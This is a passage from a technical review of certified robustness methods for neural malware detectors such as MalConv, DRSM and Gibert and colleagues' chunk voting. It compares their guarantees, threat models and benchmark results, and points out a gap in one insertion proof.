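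On Sleipnir2, raising the deletion rate to as much as 99.5% barely reduces accuracy. At 99.9%, accuracy falls to 83.7%, and the classifier abstains on 3.4% of the files. On VTFeed, accuracy falls at much lower deletion rates, and is 86.9% at a rate where it is still 98.1% on Sleipnir2. VTFeed's terms of use prevented the team from using it on their computing cluster, so they ran fewer experiments on it and have no figures for 99.5%.

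Clean accuracy understates the loss for a malware detector. Because false alarms stay at 0.5%, nearly all the errors are missed malware. At 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2, the detector missed 6.8% of the malicious files, while ordinary MalConv missed 1.8%. By the same calculation, the detector appears to have missed about a quarter of the malware on VTFeed at 99% deletion.

The certified shares are small because the programs are large. The shares imply a typical file size of about 250 KB for Sleipnir2 and 500 KB for VTFeed. At 99.5% deletion, the share reached 9% for some Sleipnir2 files. If 137 bytes make up 9% of a file, the whole file is only about 1,500 bytes, and each copy left after deletion keeps about seven or eight of them.

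The main certificate's radius for arbitrary edits still holds under MalConv's length limit, which is 2 MB in these experiments, but the slightly larger radius for insertions doesn't. Inserting a byte into a longer file pushes another byte off the end. In the proof, this has the same effect as a substitution because the input loses one element and gains another.

### Why accuracy survives such heavy deletion

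Surprisingly, a detector can work with copies of a file that each keep only half a percent of its bytes. One explanation from Huang and colleagues is that the smoothed classifier uses 1,000 copies, which together contain almost the whole file. This is true at 99.5% deletion, where the copies contain 99.3% of the bytes between them. They argue that it is also true at 99.9% deletion, but there the copies contain only about 63%.

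Coverage is a poor explanation because each vote is based on only one copy. A file with a radius of 137 can have at most about six dissenting votes among the 4,000. So for at least half of the Sleipnir2 files, nearly every copy was enough on its own to determine the label.

Their other suggestion, that malware detection may be easy on these datasets, fits better. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of a 250 KB program has about 1,250 bytes, which were on average 200 positions apart in the original. Only about six pairs of neighbouring bytes survive together, so hardly any instruction or text string remains intact. MalConv reads the copy in two or three windows of 500 bytes, each drawn from a stretch of some 100,000 bytes of the original. One can still estimate from the copy how large the file was, how often each byte value occurred, and in which broad region. Huang and colleagues suggest that file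 size, byte frequencies, and signals that a file repeats in many places could survive deletion.

Such crude signals may separate the benign files in Sleipnir2 from the malware for reasons that have little to do with malicious behaviour. All the benign files come from one Windows installation and all the malware from a public repository, so a model could learn to recognise the source. A random split puts files from both sources into the training and test sets, so the test would not expose this shortcut. Huang and colleagues report no experiment on which signals the model uses. On VTFeed, where both classes come from the same feed, accuracy falls much faster, as one would expect if Sleipnir2 were unusually easy.

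The sharp drop at 99.9% may also be due to a difference between training and testing. Every copy kept at least 500 bytes during training, but there was no minimum during testing, so a copy of a 250 KB program had only about 250 bytes.

### Unequal thresholds for malicious and benign files

A simple majority vote protects both labels equally, but attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore require different vote shares for the two labels. With a threshold of 5%, a file is labeled malicious if more than 5% of its copies are classified as malicious, so it is labeled benign only if at least 95% are classified as benign. In the radius formula, ν becomes 0.05 for malicious files and 0.95 for benign ones.

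Lowering the threshold would normally cause more false alarms. To keep them at 0.5%, the team readjusted the base classifier's own threshold each time. These are the results for Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion:

| Votes needed for "malicious" | Median radius, malicious files (ceiling) | Median radius, benign files (ceiling) | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) | 6.8% |
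| 5% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) | 6.9% |

At 5%, the radius for malicious files is more than four times as large as with a simple majority, and the detector misses no more malware. This works better than raising the deletion rate to 99.9%, which gives a slightly larger radius but lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points.

Lowering the threshold below about 1% does not increase the median radius further, although the maximum possible radius keeps rising. A lower threshold requires a stricter base classifier, which flags fewer copies of real malware. The median radius of 582 corresponds to a vote share of about 96%, and the median of 506 to about 93%.

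Unequal thresholds also relax the limit on the certified share of a file. The constant 0.69 is −ln ν for a simple majority, and it rises to 3.0 for malicious files at a 5% threshold. Still, 578 bytes is only 0.23% of a 250 KB program.

Benign files lose nearly all of their protection in exchange. That is acceptable if nobody wants to cause false alarms, but someone who does might need only a few edits to get a legitimate program blocked.

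### Counting whole instructions

Counting units larger than bytes can also extend the guarantee. Huang and colleagues use Ghidra, a disassembler that translates machine code into readable instructions, to group the bytes of each instruction into one element. Bytes in headers, data and padding remain separate elements. The method then deletes whole elements, and the radius is the number of elements an attacker can insert, delete or replace.

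The proof and the ceilings stay the same, since neither depends on what an element is. The accuracies are similar as well:

| Deletion rate | Accuracy, byte level | Accuracy, instruction level | Median radius, instruction level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 86.1% | 689 |

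Huang and colleagues consider the instruction-level guarantee the stronger one because 137 elements can contain more than 137 bytes. The gain can be several-fold if the attacker edits the code section, but there is none in headers and data, where each byte is its own element. Headers and data seem to make up most of a typical program. The median shares they report imply that a typical Sleipnir2 file has only about a tenth fewer elements than bytes.

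The guarantee also depends on the disassembler, because distance is measured between the two sequences of elements that Ghidra produces. Changing one byte can change where Ghidra splits the instructions after it, so a small edit to the bytes may count as many edits to the elements. A radius of 137 elements therefore does not necessarily cover every change to 137 bytes.

### Deletion compared with masking

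Huang and colleagues prove that deletion gives at least as good a bound against substitutions as masking does at the same rate and vote share. The difference is tiny for long files.

When the rates were equal, deletion had higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius, and this difference must therefore come from the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that it arises because the masked network learns more slowly.

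They infer from this comparison that their certificates are close to the best possible, at least for substitutions, because masking's certificate is provably the best for masking. This inference is weak because, unlike masked copies, shortened copies don't show where each byte came from. A shortened copy that includes an altered byte can therefore be identical to one made from the original, as in the 00 01 00 01 example. A tighter proof for deletion might certify more than masking can, but nobody has worked out how much more.

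### Computing cost

Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at 95% deletion took Huang and colleagues 65 hours of machine time, or about 17 seconds per file, which is less than a third of the time masking needed. Instruction-level certification took 140 hours. On VTFeed, which has larger files, certifying at 97% deletion took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file.

Making the copies takes almost all of this time. For a 1 MB file at 99% deletion, generating 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on a CPU. MalConv then classified all of them in 0.04 seconds on a GPU, because each had only about 10,000 bytes. For masking, the two steps took 15.6 and 0.35 seconds. Huang and colleagues did not optimise their code and note that making the copies in parallel or on the GPU could be faster.

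Training on Sleipnir2 took 39 hours at 95% deletion, compared with 22 hours for ordinary MalConv. The model trained with deletion stopped improving after about 50 passes through the data, while ordinary MalConv took 15 and the masked version took 90.

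## Voting over fixed chunks of a program

Attackers often add kilobytes to a program, far more than the 137 edits that random deletion typically certifies. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) certifies changes of hundreds of kilobytes by assuming a more limited attacker, who overwrites one contiguous run of bytes. Its detector, De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv, cuts the first 2 MB of a program into equal chunks, labels each chunk with a MalConv network and returns the majority label.

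### A defence against patches on images

The idea comes from *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). A patch on an image models a physical attack, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker controls every pixel inside a small square and none outside it.

Random masking gives poor certificates against a patch because it allows for altered pixels anywhere in the image. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, if each masked copy shows four pixels chosen at random, 46% of the copies show part of the patch. If each copy shows a 2 × 2 block instead, only 25% do, because 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch.

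Showing neighbouring pixels together also reduces the number of possible copies. On MNIST, there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in random masking, but only 784 positions for a block. Levine and Feizi can therefore classify every copy and count the votes exactly, which is why they call the method de-randomized.

Vertical bands worked better than blocks. A band of s columns can start at any column, so an m × m patch overlaps m + s − 1 bands. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a 5 × 5 patch overlaps 8 of the 32 bands of width 4, and a margin of more than 16 votes guarantees the label. The method had a certified accuracy of 57.6% against these patches and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%, although it did better on MNIST. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified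 13.9% of images against 42 × 42-pixel patches.

### From bands to chunks

DRSM pads programs shorter than 2 MB with zeros and truncates longer ones. It then divides the input into n non-overlapping chunks of w bytes. In the code that Saha and colleagues published, each chunk position has its own network, trained on that part of every file. DRSM classifies a program as malware if the vote is tied.

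Starting a chunk at every byte, as Levine and Feizi start a band at every column, would take two million network runs per file. Separate chunks avoid this with very little loss of robustness. With overlapping chunks, a patch of p bytes can affect about (p + w)/L of the votes, where w is the chunk length and L is the input length. With separate chunks, the share is the same if p is a multiple of w, and otherwise higher by less than one vote.

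Each byte is in only one chunk, so an exact count should take about as much computation as one ordinary MalConv pass over the file.

### The margin rule

1. A patch of p bytes that starts at a chunk boundary touches ceil(p/w) chunks, where ceil means rounding up. If it starts elsewhere, it can spill into one more. It therefore touches at most D = ceil(p/w) + 1 chunks.
2. Every other chunk has the same bytes as before and goes to the same network, so its label stays the same.
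3. In the worst case, all D touched chunks switch labels, which lowers the margin by 2D.
4. A "malicious" label is therefore safe if its margin is at least 2D, because a tie counts as malware. A "benign" label needs a margin above 2D.

The formula for D is one too high when p is one more than a multiple of w. For example, a single byte lies in only one chunk, but the formula gives 2.

These are the votes that a malicious program filling the whole 2 MB needs:

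| Patch size | 8 chunks of 256 KB | 24 chunks of 85 KB |
|---|---|---|
| 50 KB | D = 2, 6 of 8 votes | D = 2, 14 of 24 votes |
| 250 KB | D = 2, 6 of 8 votes | D = 4, 16 of 24 votes |
| 500 KB | D = 3, 7 of 8 votes | D = 7, 19 of 24 votes |
| 750 KB | D = 4, 8 of 8 votes | D = 10, 22 of 24 votes |
| 900 KB | not possible | D = 12, 24 of 24 votes |

Narrow chunks require a smaller majority because the chunks that overlap the patch contain less unmodified content. Whether using narrow chunks certifies more files depends on how well the networks can label such short pieces.

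### Training data and the PACE collection

Saha and colleagues started from a MalConv network that the security company Endgame had trained on Ember, a collection of 800,000 programs from 2017. They trained it further on 278,000 programs from VTFeed and 31,000 from their own collection. All the test files come from that last collection, which is the newest of the three.

Researchers rarely publish benign programs because of copyright, and often release only features extracted from them. Saha and colleagues gathered about 15,500 benign programs in August 2022 for their collection, PACE (Publicly Accessible Collection(s) of Executables). About half came from SourceForge, most of the others from download sites such as CNET and Softonic, and only 89 from Windows. They publish each program's web address and a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether a later download is the same file. A second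 version from September 2023 has 18,500 files. The malware is from VirusShare.

A MalConv network trained on Ember and VTFeed was 98.9% accurate on VTFeed's test files but flagged 12.2% of the benign PACE files as malware. This shows why newer and more varied benign files matter. Still, the benign and malicious test files come from different sources, as in Sleipnir2, so a network could again learn to recognise the source.

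### Accuracy against certified patch size

Ordinary MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.61% on the test files. The last two columns of the table apply the margin rule to equal patch sizes, using the certified accuracies Saha and colleagues report for each D.

| Chunks | Chunk width | Clean accuracy | Certified at D = 2 | Certified, 250 KB patch | Certified, 500 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
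| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% | 12.20% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.90% | 24.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 38.82% | 21.81% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.10% | 21.26% |

Clean accuracy falls as the chunks get narrower. Saha and colleagues found that a narrow chunk is less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable label. They also note that majority voting weights every chunk equally, although the header is generally more informative than the data.

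Certified accuracy at D = 2 rises steadily with the number of chunks, but D = 2 corresponds to a patch of up to 512 KB with four chunks and only 85 KB with 24. The trend is much less clear at equal patch sizes. Against a 250 KB patch, using eight chunks certifies more files than using 12, 16 or 20. The share of files certified is about four percentage points lower than with 24 chunks, but clean accuracy is more than seven points higher. Eight chunks look like the better choice if large patches are the main concern.

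With 24 chunks, certified accuracy is 49.91% for a 160 KB patch, 34.75% for 320 KB, 13.68% for 650 KB and 5.36% for 800 KB. Shrinking the patch below the width of one chunk doesn't raise certified accuracy above 53.97%, because even a 10 KB patch can straddle a boundary and affect two chunks (D = 2).

### Short programs have too few votes

Even against a small patch, the detector with 24 chunks certifies only 54% of the test files, although it labels 90% correctly. Padding may be one cause. A 250 KB program fills three of the 24 chunks, and the other 21 contain only zeros. Saha and colleagues report that the networks label such chunks more or less at random, and that DRSM ignores the padding.

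The reported clean accuracy supports the view that padding is not counted in the vote. A trained network gives every chunk of zeros the same label, so if padding counted, 21 votes unrelated to the program would decide the label of a 250 KB file. An accuracy of 90% would then be hard to reach unless most programs were much larger.

Missing votes probably explain much of the low certified accuracy, but random votes from padding do not explain it. At D = 2, a malicious program needs a margin of four votes, so at least four of its chunks must have content. The program must therefore be larger than 1.5 MB if n is 4, 768 KB if n is 8, and 256 KB if n is 24. A benign program needs five chunks with content, so it must be larger than 341 KB even if n is 24. The typical file size was about 250 KB in Sleipnir2 and 500 KB in VTFeed. With more chunks, more of the shorter programs can have enough votes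 to be certified, which would also explain why certified accuracy at D = 2 rises while clean accuracy falls.

The results on the training files support the same conclusion. With four chunks, DRSM labelled 99.49% of them correctly but certified only 14.74%. The networks were trained on these files, so disagreement between chunks probably did not cause most of this gap.

With four chunks, the certificate can never cover a benign program, because even a 4–0 vote does not exceed a margin of four, so the 12.2% must all be malware. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) required a margin above 2D for malware too in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers*, an early version of the work, and certified no files with four chunks. In the same experiments, they cut a 250 KB input into 25 chunks of 10 KB and certified 62.3% of files against a 20 KB patch, with a clean accuracy of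 99.4%. Narrow chunks therefore seem to work on shorter inputs, but these figures come from training files and may be too favourable.

*Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers* (Lee, 2025) presents two models that outperformed DRSM. The first, DRSM2, makes better use of the networks when the file is small. The second adapts PatchCleanser, an image defence whose classifier sees a large part of the input at once. DRSM2 had higher clean and certified accuracies, but the PatchCleanser model could certify against large patches that DRSM2 cannot handle.

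### One patch or many scattered bytes

A certificate for a 250 KB patch and one for 137 edits cover different attackers, so the first is not 1,800 times as strong as the second. In a 250 KB program, an attacker with a single patch has at most about 250,000 places to start it, while an attacker who may overwrite any 137 bytes can choose their positions in more than 10^504 ways.

Scattered edits use up the vote margin much faster. Suppose all 24 chunks of a 2 MB program receive the label "malicious", and an attacker overwrites 13 bytes, each in a different chunk. In the worst case all 13 labels change, and "benign" wins the vote 13 to 11. With eight chunks, five bytes are enough. A 250 KB program has only three votes at n = 24, so two bytes could reverse the result.

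*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends the margin rule to several patches by adding up their D values. This formula counts two chunks for every single-byte patch, so with a unanimous vote of 24 chunks it certifies only six scattered bytes. Counting one chunk per byte raises the limit to 12, still far below 137.

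Conversely, random deletion with a radius of 137 certifies robustness to any patch of up to 137 bytes, but not to longer ones. Neither guarantee implies the other, so a defender has to decide which attacker is more likely.

The 13-byte attack is a worst case that the proof cannot exclude. A real network would rarely change its label for an 85 KB chunk because of one byte, so an attacker would probably have to change many bytes in each chunk. Saha and colleagues did not test an attack that alters every chunk. They consider it feasible but challenging, because the attacker would need to know the chunk size and find bytes in each chunk that can change without breaking the program.

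### An inserted byte shifts every later chunk

Saha and colleagues define an attacker who may modify existing bytes or add new ones within one contiguous part of the file. The margin rule does not cover all of these additions. Take an input of eight bytes in chunks of two, and insert 41 at the front:

```
original   [4D 5A]  [90 00]  [03 7F]  [1C 22]
edited     [41 4D]  [5A 90]  [00 03]  [7F 1C]
```

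The last byte, 22, no longer fits in the input. If the networks label all four original chunks "malicious", the margin is four. For one byte the formula gives D = 2, so the rule would certify the file. But every chunk has changed, and if the networks label the new chunks "benign", all four votes go to "benign". Step 2 of the proof assumes that chunks outside the patch stay the same, but after an insertion only the chunks before the inserted byte do.

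In practice, shifting an 85 KB chunk by one byte keeps nearly all the same bytes in it, so many labels may stay the same. A longer insertion is more disruptive because each network specialises in one position. Inserting a full chunk at the front, for example, sends every later chunk to a network trained on a different part of the file.

Bytes added at the end of a program do not shift the existing bytes. They can change the label of the last, partly filled chunk, which reduces the winner's margin by two. Each new chunk they fill adds one vote for the other label and reduces the margin by one. The total loss is at most ceil(p/w) + 2, which is always less than 2D, so the certificate covers appended content.

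Saha and colleagues suspect that shifting explains why an attack that lengthens the DOS header succeeded against DRSM more often than most other attacks did. They placed this attack inside their threat model in an earlier version of the paper, but only partially inside it in the published version. As a remedy for shifting, they suggest extracting a file's sections and training separate classifiers on them. Gibert and colleagues instead align headers and sections with the chunk boundaries, which allows certificates for inserted content.

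### The dispute over the threat model

Huang and colleagues criticise the first version of DRSM for assuming a patch attacker. They argue that research on malware evasion does not widely make this assumption, and that many published attacks easily break it. They also object that the design needs fixed-width input and reduces patch attacks to the kind of gradient-based attacks common in image research.

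The strongest objection is to the patch attacker, since an attacker who can change bytes in several places has no reason to keep to one. The fixed width is also a limitation, but Huang and colleagues' own MalConv networks also process only the first 2 MB. The remark about gradients does not apply to the certificate, because the margin rule holds for any patch content, however the attacker found it.

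Saha and colleagues answer only briefly, describing random deletion as concurrent work with a different smoothing scheme and threat model. They acknowledge that real attackers may change several separate blocks, and they tested DRSM against such attacks but give no guarantee against them.

Gibert and colleagues make the opposite complaint about random deletion, arguing that a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits is of little use when the strongest attacks usually change thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues defend small radii with an experiment on YARA, a widely used tool that detects malware with hand-written rules. They ran a public rule set on a sample of VTFeed and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits. The experiment shows that small numbers of edits matter for detectors that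 look for fixed patterns, but attackers on neural networks might not limit themselves to so few.

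## Chunk voting that also covers inserted content

DRSM cannot certify robustness to content inserted inside a program, because the insertion shifts every later chunk. It also gives short programs too few votes. Gibert and colleagues' 2024 detector reduces both problems with smaller chunks and a padding step. The padding is meant to extend the chunk-voting guarantee to new content between or inside a program's sections. Gibert, Zizzo and Le had already certified chunk voting against patches and appended bytes in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (2023).

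### Many small chunks and one network

Gibert and colleagues fix the chunk size z at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes, so the number of chunks grows with the file. At 512 bytes, a 10 KB program has 20 chunks and a 250 KB program has 500. In DRSM's 24-chunk version, the 250 KB program occupies three of the 24 chunks.

One network classifies all the chunks. In each training pass, it receives one chunk from each file, cut from a random position and given the file's label. To classify a program, the detector cuts it into chunks starting at the first byte, labels each chunk and returns the majority label, counting ties as malicious.

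Because one network classifies every chunk, a chunk that an insertion moves to a later position keeps its label as long as its bytes stay the same. In DRSM, the moved chunk would go to a different network.

Voting also limits the influence of a short run of bytes, which can dominate an ordinary MalConv score. In a 250 KB program, a 512-byte chunk has one vote out of 500.

The method is fast, taking 0.054 seconds per file on a CPU compared with 0.013 for ordinary MalConv. It also labels every chunk, which gives analysts a map of the file. Gibert and colleagues plotted these maps for two malware families and found that they were similar within each family but differed between the two.

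### Padding sections to the chunk boundary

Before cutting a program, the detector adds zeros to the end of the headers and of each section until their lengths are multiples of z. The zeros exist only in the detector's copy. Here is a tiny program with chunks of four bytes, in which two dots stand for an added zero. The attacker inserts a new section of six bytes between the code and the data:

```
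original
  headers   [4D 5A 90 03]  [7F 1C .. ..]
  code      [55 8B EC ..]
  data      [48 69 21 ..]

edited
  headers   [4D 5A 90 03]  [7F 1C .. ..]
  code      [55 8B EC ..]
  new       [41 41 41 41]  [41 41 .. ..]
  data      [48 69 21 ..]
```

The new bytes fill two chunks of their own, and the four original chunks stay intact. Without the padding, the original program would be cut into 4D 5A 90 03, 7F 1C 55 8B and EC 48 69 21. The same insertion would then split the last chunk and spread its bytes over three others.

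Windows programs already follow a similar rule. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, the optional header stores a file alignment value, which is 512 bytes by default and can be any power of two from 512 bytes to 64 KB. The headers' total size is a multiple of this value, and each section's size and starting position in the file must be too. With the default alignment, section boundaries therefore fall on 512-byte chunk boundaries without any padding, though larger chunks often need it.

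### The insertion rule

As with DRSM, an overwritten chunk can reduce the margin by two, while a new chunk reduces it by at most one because it had no vote before.

Gibert and colleagues therefore ask for a smaller margin against insertions than against patches. For a payload of p bytes, they set

D = ceil(p/z) + 1

and certify a "malicious" label if its margin is at least D, where the patch rule requires 2D. A "benign" label needs one more vote of margin in both cases, because it loses ties. The payload fills up to ceil(p/z) chunks, and the extra 1 allows for an existing chunk that it partly overlaps.

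For a malicious program with 500 chunks of 512 bytes and a payload of 10,000 bytes, D is 21. The insertion rule certifies the label if at least 261 chunks are labelled malicious, while the patch rule requires at least 271. If there are several payloads, Gibert and colleagues add their D values.

### A payload that spills into a new chunk

The insertion rule is one vote too lenient in some cases. The following count is an independent check and does not come from the paper.

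Suppose a program has eight chunks of four bytes, five labelled malicious and three benign. The last chunk holds three bytes of extra data after the sections, and its label is malicious. An attacker appends two bytes. The first fills the free place in the last chunk and the second starts a ninth chunk. D is 2 and the margin is 2, so the rule certifies the program. In the worst case, the votes change like this:

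| | Malicious | Benign | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The last chunk changes its label | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The new chunk is labelled benign | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The margin falls by three, and the program passes as benign.

The mistake is in the proof in the paper's appendix. Gibert and colleagues correctly show that an attack changes each label's number of votes by at most D. For patches, they conclude that the winner may lose D votes while the other label gains D, so the margin must be 2D. For insertions, they require a margin of only D, although the same argument would again give 2D. Counting the two labels separately gives the exact margin for a payload added at the end of a file. The winner loses at most one vote, from the partly filled chunk, and the other label gains at most D, so a margin of D + 1 is enough.

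### Where alignment solves the problem

Whether the shortfall occurs depends on where the payload goes. A payload that starts at a chunk boundary and changes no existing byte affects only ceil(p/z) votes, one fewer than the rule allows. This happens when someone appends data to a program whose last section ends at a chunk boundary and has nothing after it. Padding ensures that the section ends at a chunk boundary, but not that nothing follows it.

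Adding a section also requires a new entry in the headers' section table and new file positions in the entries for later sections. The drawing above omits these edits, and the theorem assumes that the payload is the only difference between the two files. In a working program, at least one header chunk also changes, which can reduce the vote margin by two.

These are the largest possible losses if all the edited header fields lie in one chunk:

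| Where the payload goes | Existing chunks that change | Largest loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| After the last byte, at a chunk boundary | none | D − 1 |
| After the last byte, in a partly filled chunk | the last chunk | D + 1 |
| In a new section | a header chunk | D + 1 |
| At the end of a section with a partly filled last chunk | that chunk and a header chunk | D + 3 |

If the chunks are small, the edited header fields may lie in two of them, which adds two more votes to the loss in the last two rows.

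To cover inserted content, the detector can require a margin of at least one vote for each new chunk plus two for each existing chunk that the attack might change. For programs with hundreds of chunks, the extra votes make little difference.

### Insertions in the middle of a section

The proof covers payloads at the end of a section, between sections, in new sections and after the last section. It does not cover a byte inserted inside a section, which shifts the rest of that section. A 100 KB code section has 200 chunks of 512 bytes, and one byte inserted at its start could change all of them, a loss of 400 votes. Padding still confines the damage to that section.

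Such insertions are harder for an attacker than adding a section, because instructions refer to code and data by address. An attacker who moves half a section must correct every reference to what has moved. This makes the gap less serious in practice, but the certificate does not rule the attack out.

### A section table that the attacker can edit

The padding step also relies on the section table for section boundaries, and the attacker can change this table because it is part of the file. If editing a few bytes changes these boundaries, the detector will pad and cut the file differently, and many chunks may change even though the attacker has inserted nothing.

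An attacker cannot change the table freely, because Windows uses it too. But Windows and security software do not always read it the same way. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) modelled how three versions of Windows load programs and compared them with several antivirus and analysis tools. It found files that run normally although a tool misreads their layout. Among files submitted to VirusTotal over 12 days in October 2020, 467 had header values that can cause such disagreements. This was rare, given that VirusTotal received about three million Windows programs a week. Most of the 467 files were probably malware, since 73% had been flagged by at least 20 antivirus products.

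Gibert and colleagues' proof assumes that the detector finds the same boundaries before and after the attack, and they did not test attacks on the table. A detector could guard against such attacks by rejecting or flagging programs with inconsistent headers. This should cause few false alarms, because Nisi and colleagues found such irregularities in only three of 2,543 benign files, and those three contained data and no code.

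Another option is to use 512-byte chunks. If a program follows the alignment rule, any content added between its sections moves the later sections by a multiple of 512 bytes. The detector could then cut at every 512th byte without using the table, and the later chunks would stay the same.

### Certified accuracy as a share of the file

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on BODMAS, which contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which left 37,742 malicious and 39,360 benign ones. The test set contains the newest files, so the detector has to classify programs newer than those it was trained on, which is harder than the random split in Sleipnir2.

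They state the size of an attack as a percentage of the file. The results for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, whose clean accuracy was 96.06%, are:

| Size of the attack | Certified accuracy, one patch | Certified accuracy, one insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 25% | 85.15% | – |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 45% | 40.26% | – |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 70% | – | 76.80% |
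| 90% | – | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Certified accuracy is nearly the same for a patch as for an insertion twice its size, because certifying against either requires nearly the same share of votes for the correct label. If the attack size is a fraction s of the file, that share is roughly 1/2 + s for a patch and 1/2 + s/2 for an insertion. A 25% patch and a 50% insertion both require about 75% of the votes, and a 45% patch and a 90% insertion both require about 95%.

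The table therefore also shows how well the chunks agree. In about 85% of the test files, at least three quarters of the chunks had the correct label, and in about 40% at least 95% did. This is surprising given that Raff and colleagues got poor results with models trained on fragments. The difference may be partly because a vote can tolerate many wrong labels, so the network does not have to recognise every piece of standard code.

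The patch results also bound the effect of the error in the insertion rule. A patch of half the payload's size requires a margin of at least D + 1, where D is the payload's value. Every file certified against a 25% patch is therefore safe against a 50% insertion in the first three rows of the placement table. Correcting the rule would lower the 85.57% by at most 0.42 percentage points and the 43.06% by at most 2.8. With chunks of 4,096 bytes, the effect could be larger, up to 4.1 points for a 50% insertion and 6.7 for a 90% insertion.

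It is unclear how the percentages account for padding. Padding gives some programs more chunks than their size on disk implies, especially with 4,096-byte chunks, so a few of them should have stayed certified against a 50% patch. But Gibert and colleagues report exactly zero for every chunk size, so they probably either measured attacks against the padded length or left padding out of this calculation.

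The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of bytes. A 50% insertion is 125 KB for a 250 KB program but only 5 KB for a 10 KB program. Attackers can choose the size of their payload, and a small program is still an ordinary size after growing by 125 KB.

### Why a payload as large as the file ends the guarantee

Suppose a program has 500 chunks and the network labels all of them malicious, which is the largest possible margin. If an attacker adds 501 chunks that the network labels benign, the vote becomes 501 to 500 for "benign", although no original chunk has changed. With 500 added chunks, the vote would be tied and the program would still count as malware. Gibert and colleagues' rule does not certify the program against the 501-chunk attack because D would be 501 and the margin is only 500.

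Alignment and better training cannot remove this limit, because an attacker can copy the payload from real benign software, and a more accurate network labels those chunks benign more reliably. The same limit applies to every method that gives each piece of content one equal vote and follows the majority. It also applies to DRSM until the added content exceeds the 2 MB that DRSM reads.

A file with 500 malicious chunks and 500 benign ones could be malware with harmless content added, or a harmless program with malicious content added. The vote count is the same in both cases, so the detector cannot guarantee that it will keep the original label in both.

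Gibert and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, and their tests confirm that accuracy drops sharply with payloads of this size. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, likewise suggest that inserted parts of benign programs sway the majority vote. No BODMAS test file is larger than 1 MB, so appending 1 MB of benign content would exceed the certificate for every file.

Replacing the simple majority with a lower threshold would raise the limit for malicious programs. Suppose a detector labels a program malicious when it classifies more than 10% of the chunks as malicious, similar to the unequal thresholds that Huang and colleagues used with random deletion. A program with 500 malicious chunks would then keep its label until the attacker had added 4,500 benign ones, nine times its own size. But to avoid false alarms, the network would have to mislabel fewer than 10% of the chunks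 in nearly every benign program. Benign programs would also lose much of their protection, as they do with random deletion. Gibert and colleagues do not report results for such a threshold.

### Chunk size and the other two networks

Besides MalConv, Gibert and colleagues tested two other networks that read raw bytes. MalConvGCT is a later version of MalConv with a second subnetwork that uses context from the whole input to suppress some regions. AvastConv has four convolutional layers with short filters and averages their responses over the input, while MalConv keeps the maximum.

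| Network | Chunk size (bytes) | Clean accuracy | 25% patch | 45% patch | 50% insertion | 90% insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 512 | 96.06% | 85.15% | 40.26% | 85.57% | 43.06% |
| MalConv | 1,024 | 92.90% | 79.25% | 31.73% | 81.03% | 34.14% |
| MalConv | 2,048 | 95.64% | 81.59% | 31.73% | 84.45% | 37.85% |
| MalConv | 4,096 | 96.23% | 79.48% | 25.34% | 83.62% | 32.04% |
| MalConvGCT | 512 | 95.75% | 84.27% | 37.69% | 84.98% | 39.45% |
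| MalConvGCT | 1,024 | 96.46% | 85.90% | 42.37% | 87.50% | 48.04% |
| MalConvGCT | 2,048 | 96.29% | 84.06% | 32.44% | 87.20% | 38.54% |
| MalConvGCT | 4,096 | 93.26% | 78.26% | 22.55% | 83.90% | 28.89% |
| AvastConv | 512 | 96.24% | 84.72% | 39.38% | 85.49% | 41.96% |
| AvastConv | 1,024 | 96.05% | 84.27% | 37.59% | 85.80% | 41.21% |
| AvastConv | 2,048 | 95.85% | 84.21% | 31.66% | 86.96% | 40.82% |
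| AvastConv | 4,096 | 95.10% | 77.00% | 20.99% | 81.40% | 26.94% |

MalConvGCT with 1,024-byte chunks has the highest certified accuracy in all four attack columns, but the best version of each of the other networks is within a few points of it except under the largest attacks. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy only slightly from the unsmoothed 96.96% for MalConv, 96.71% for MalConvGCT and 98.69% for AvastConv.

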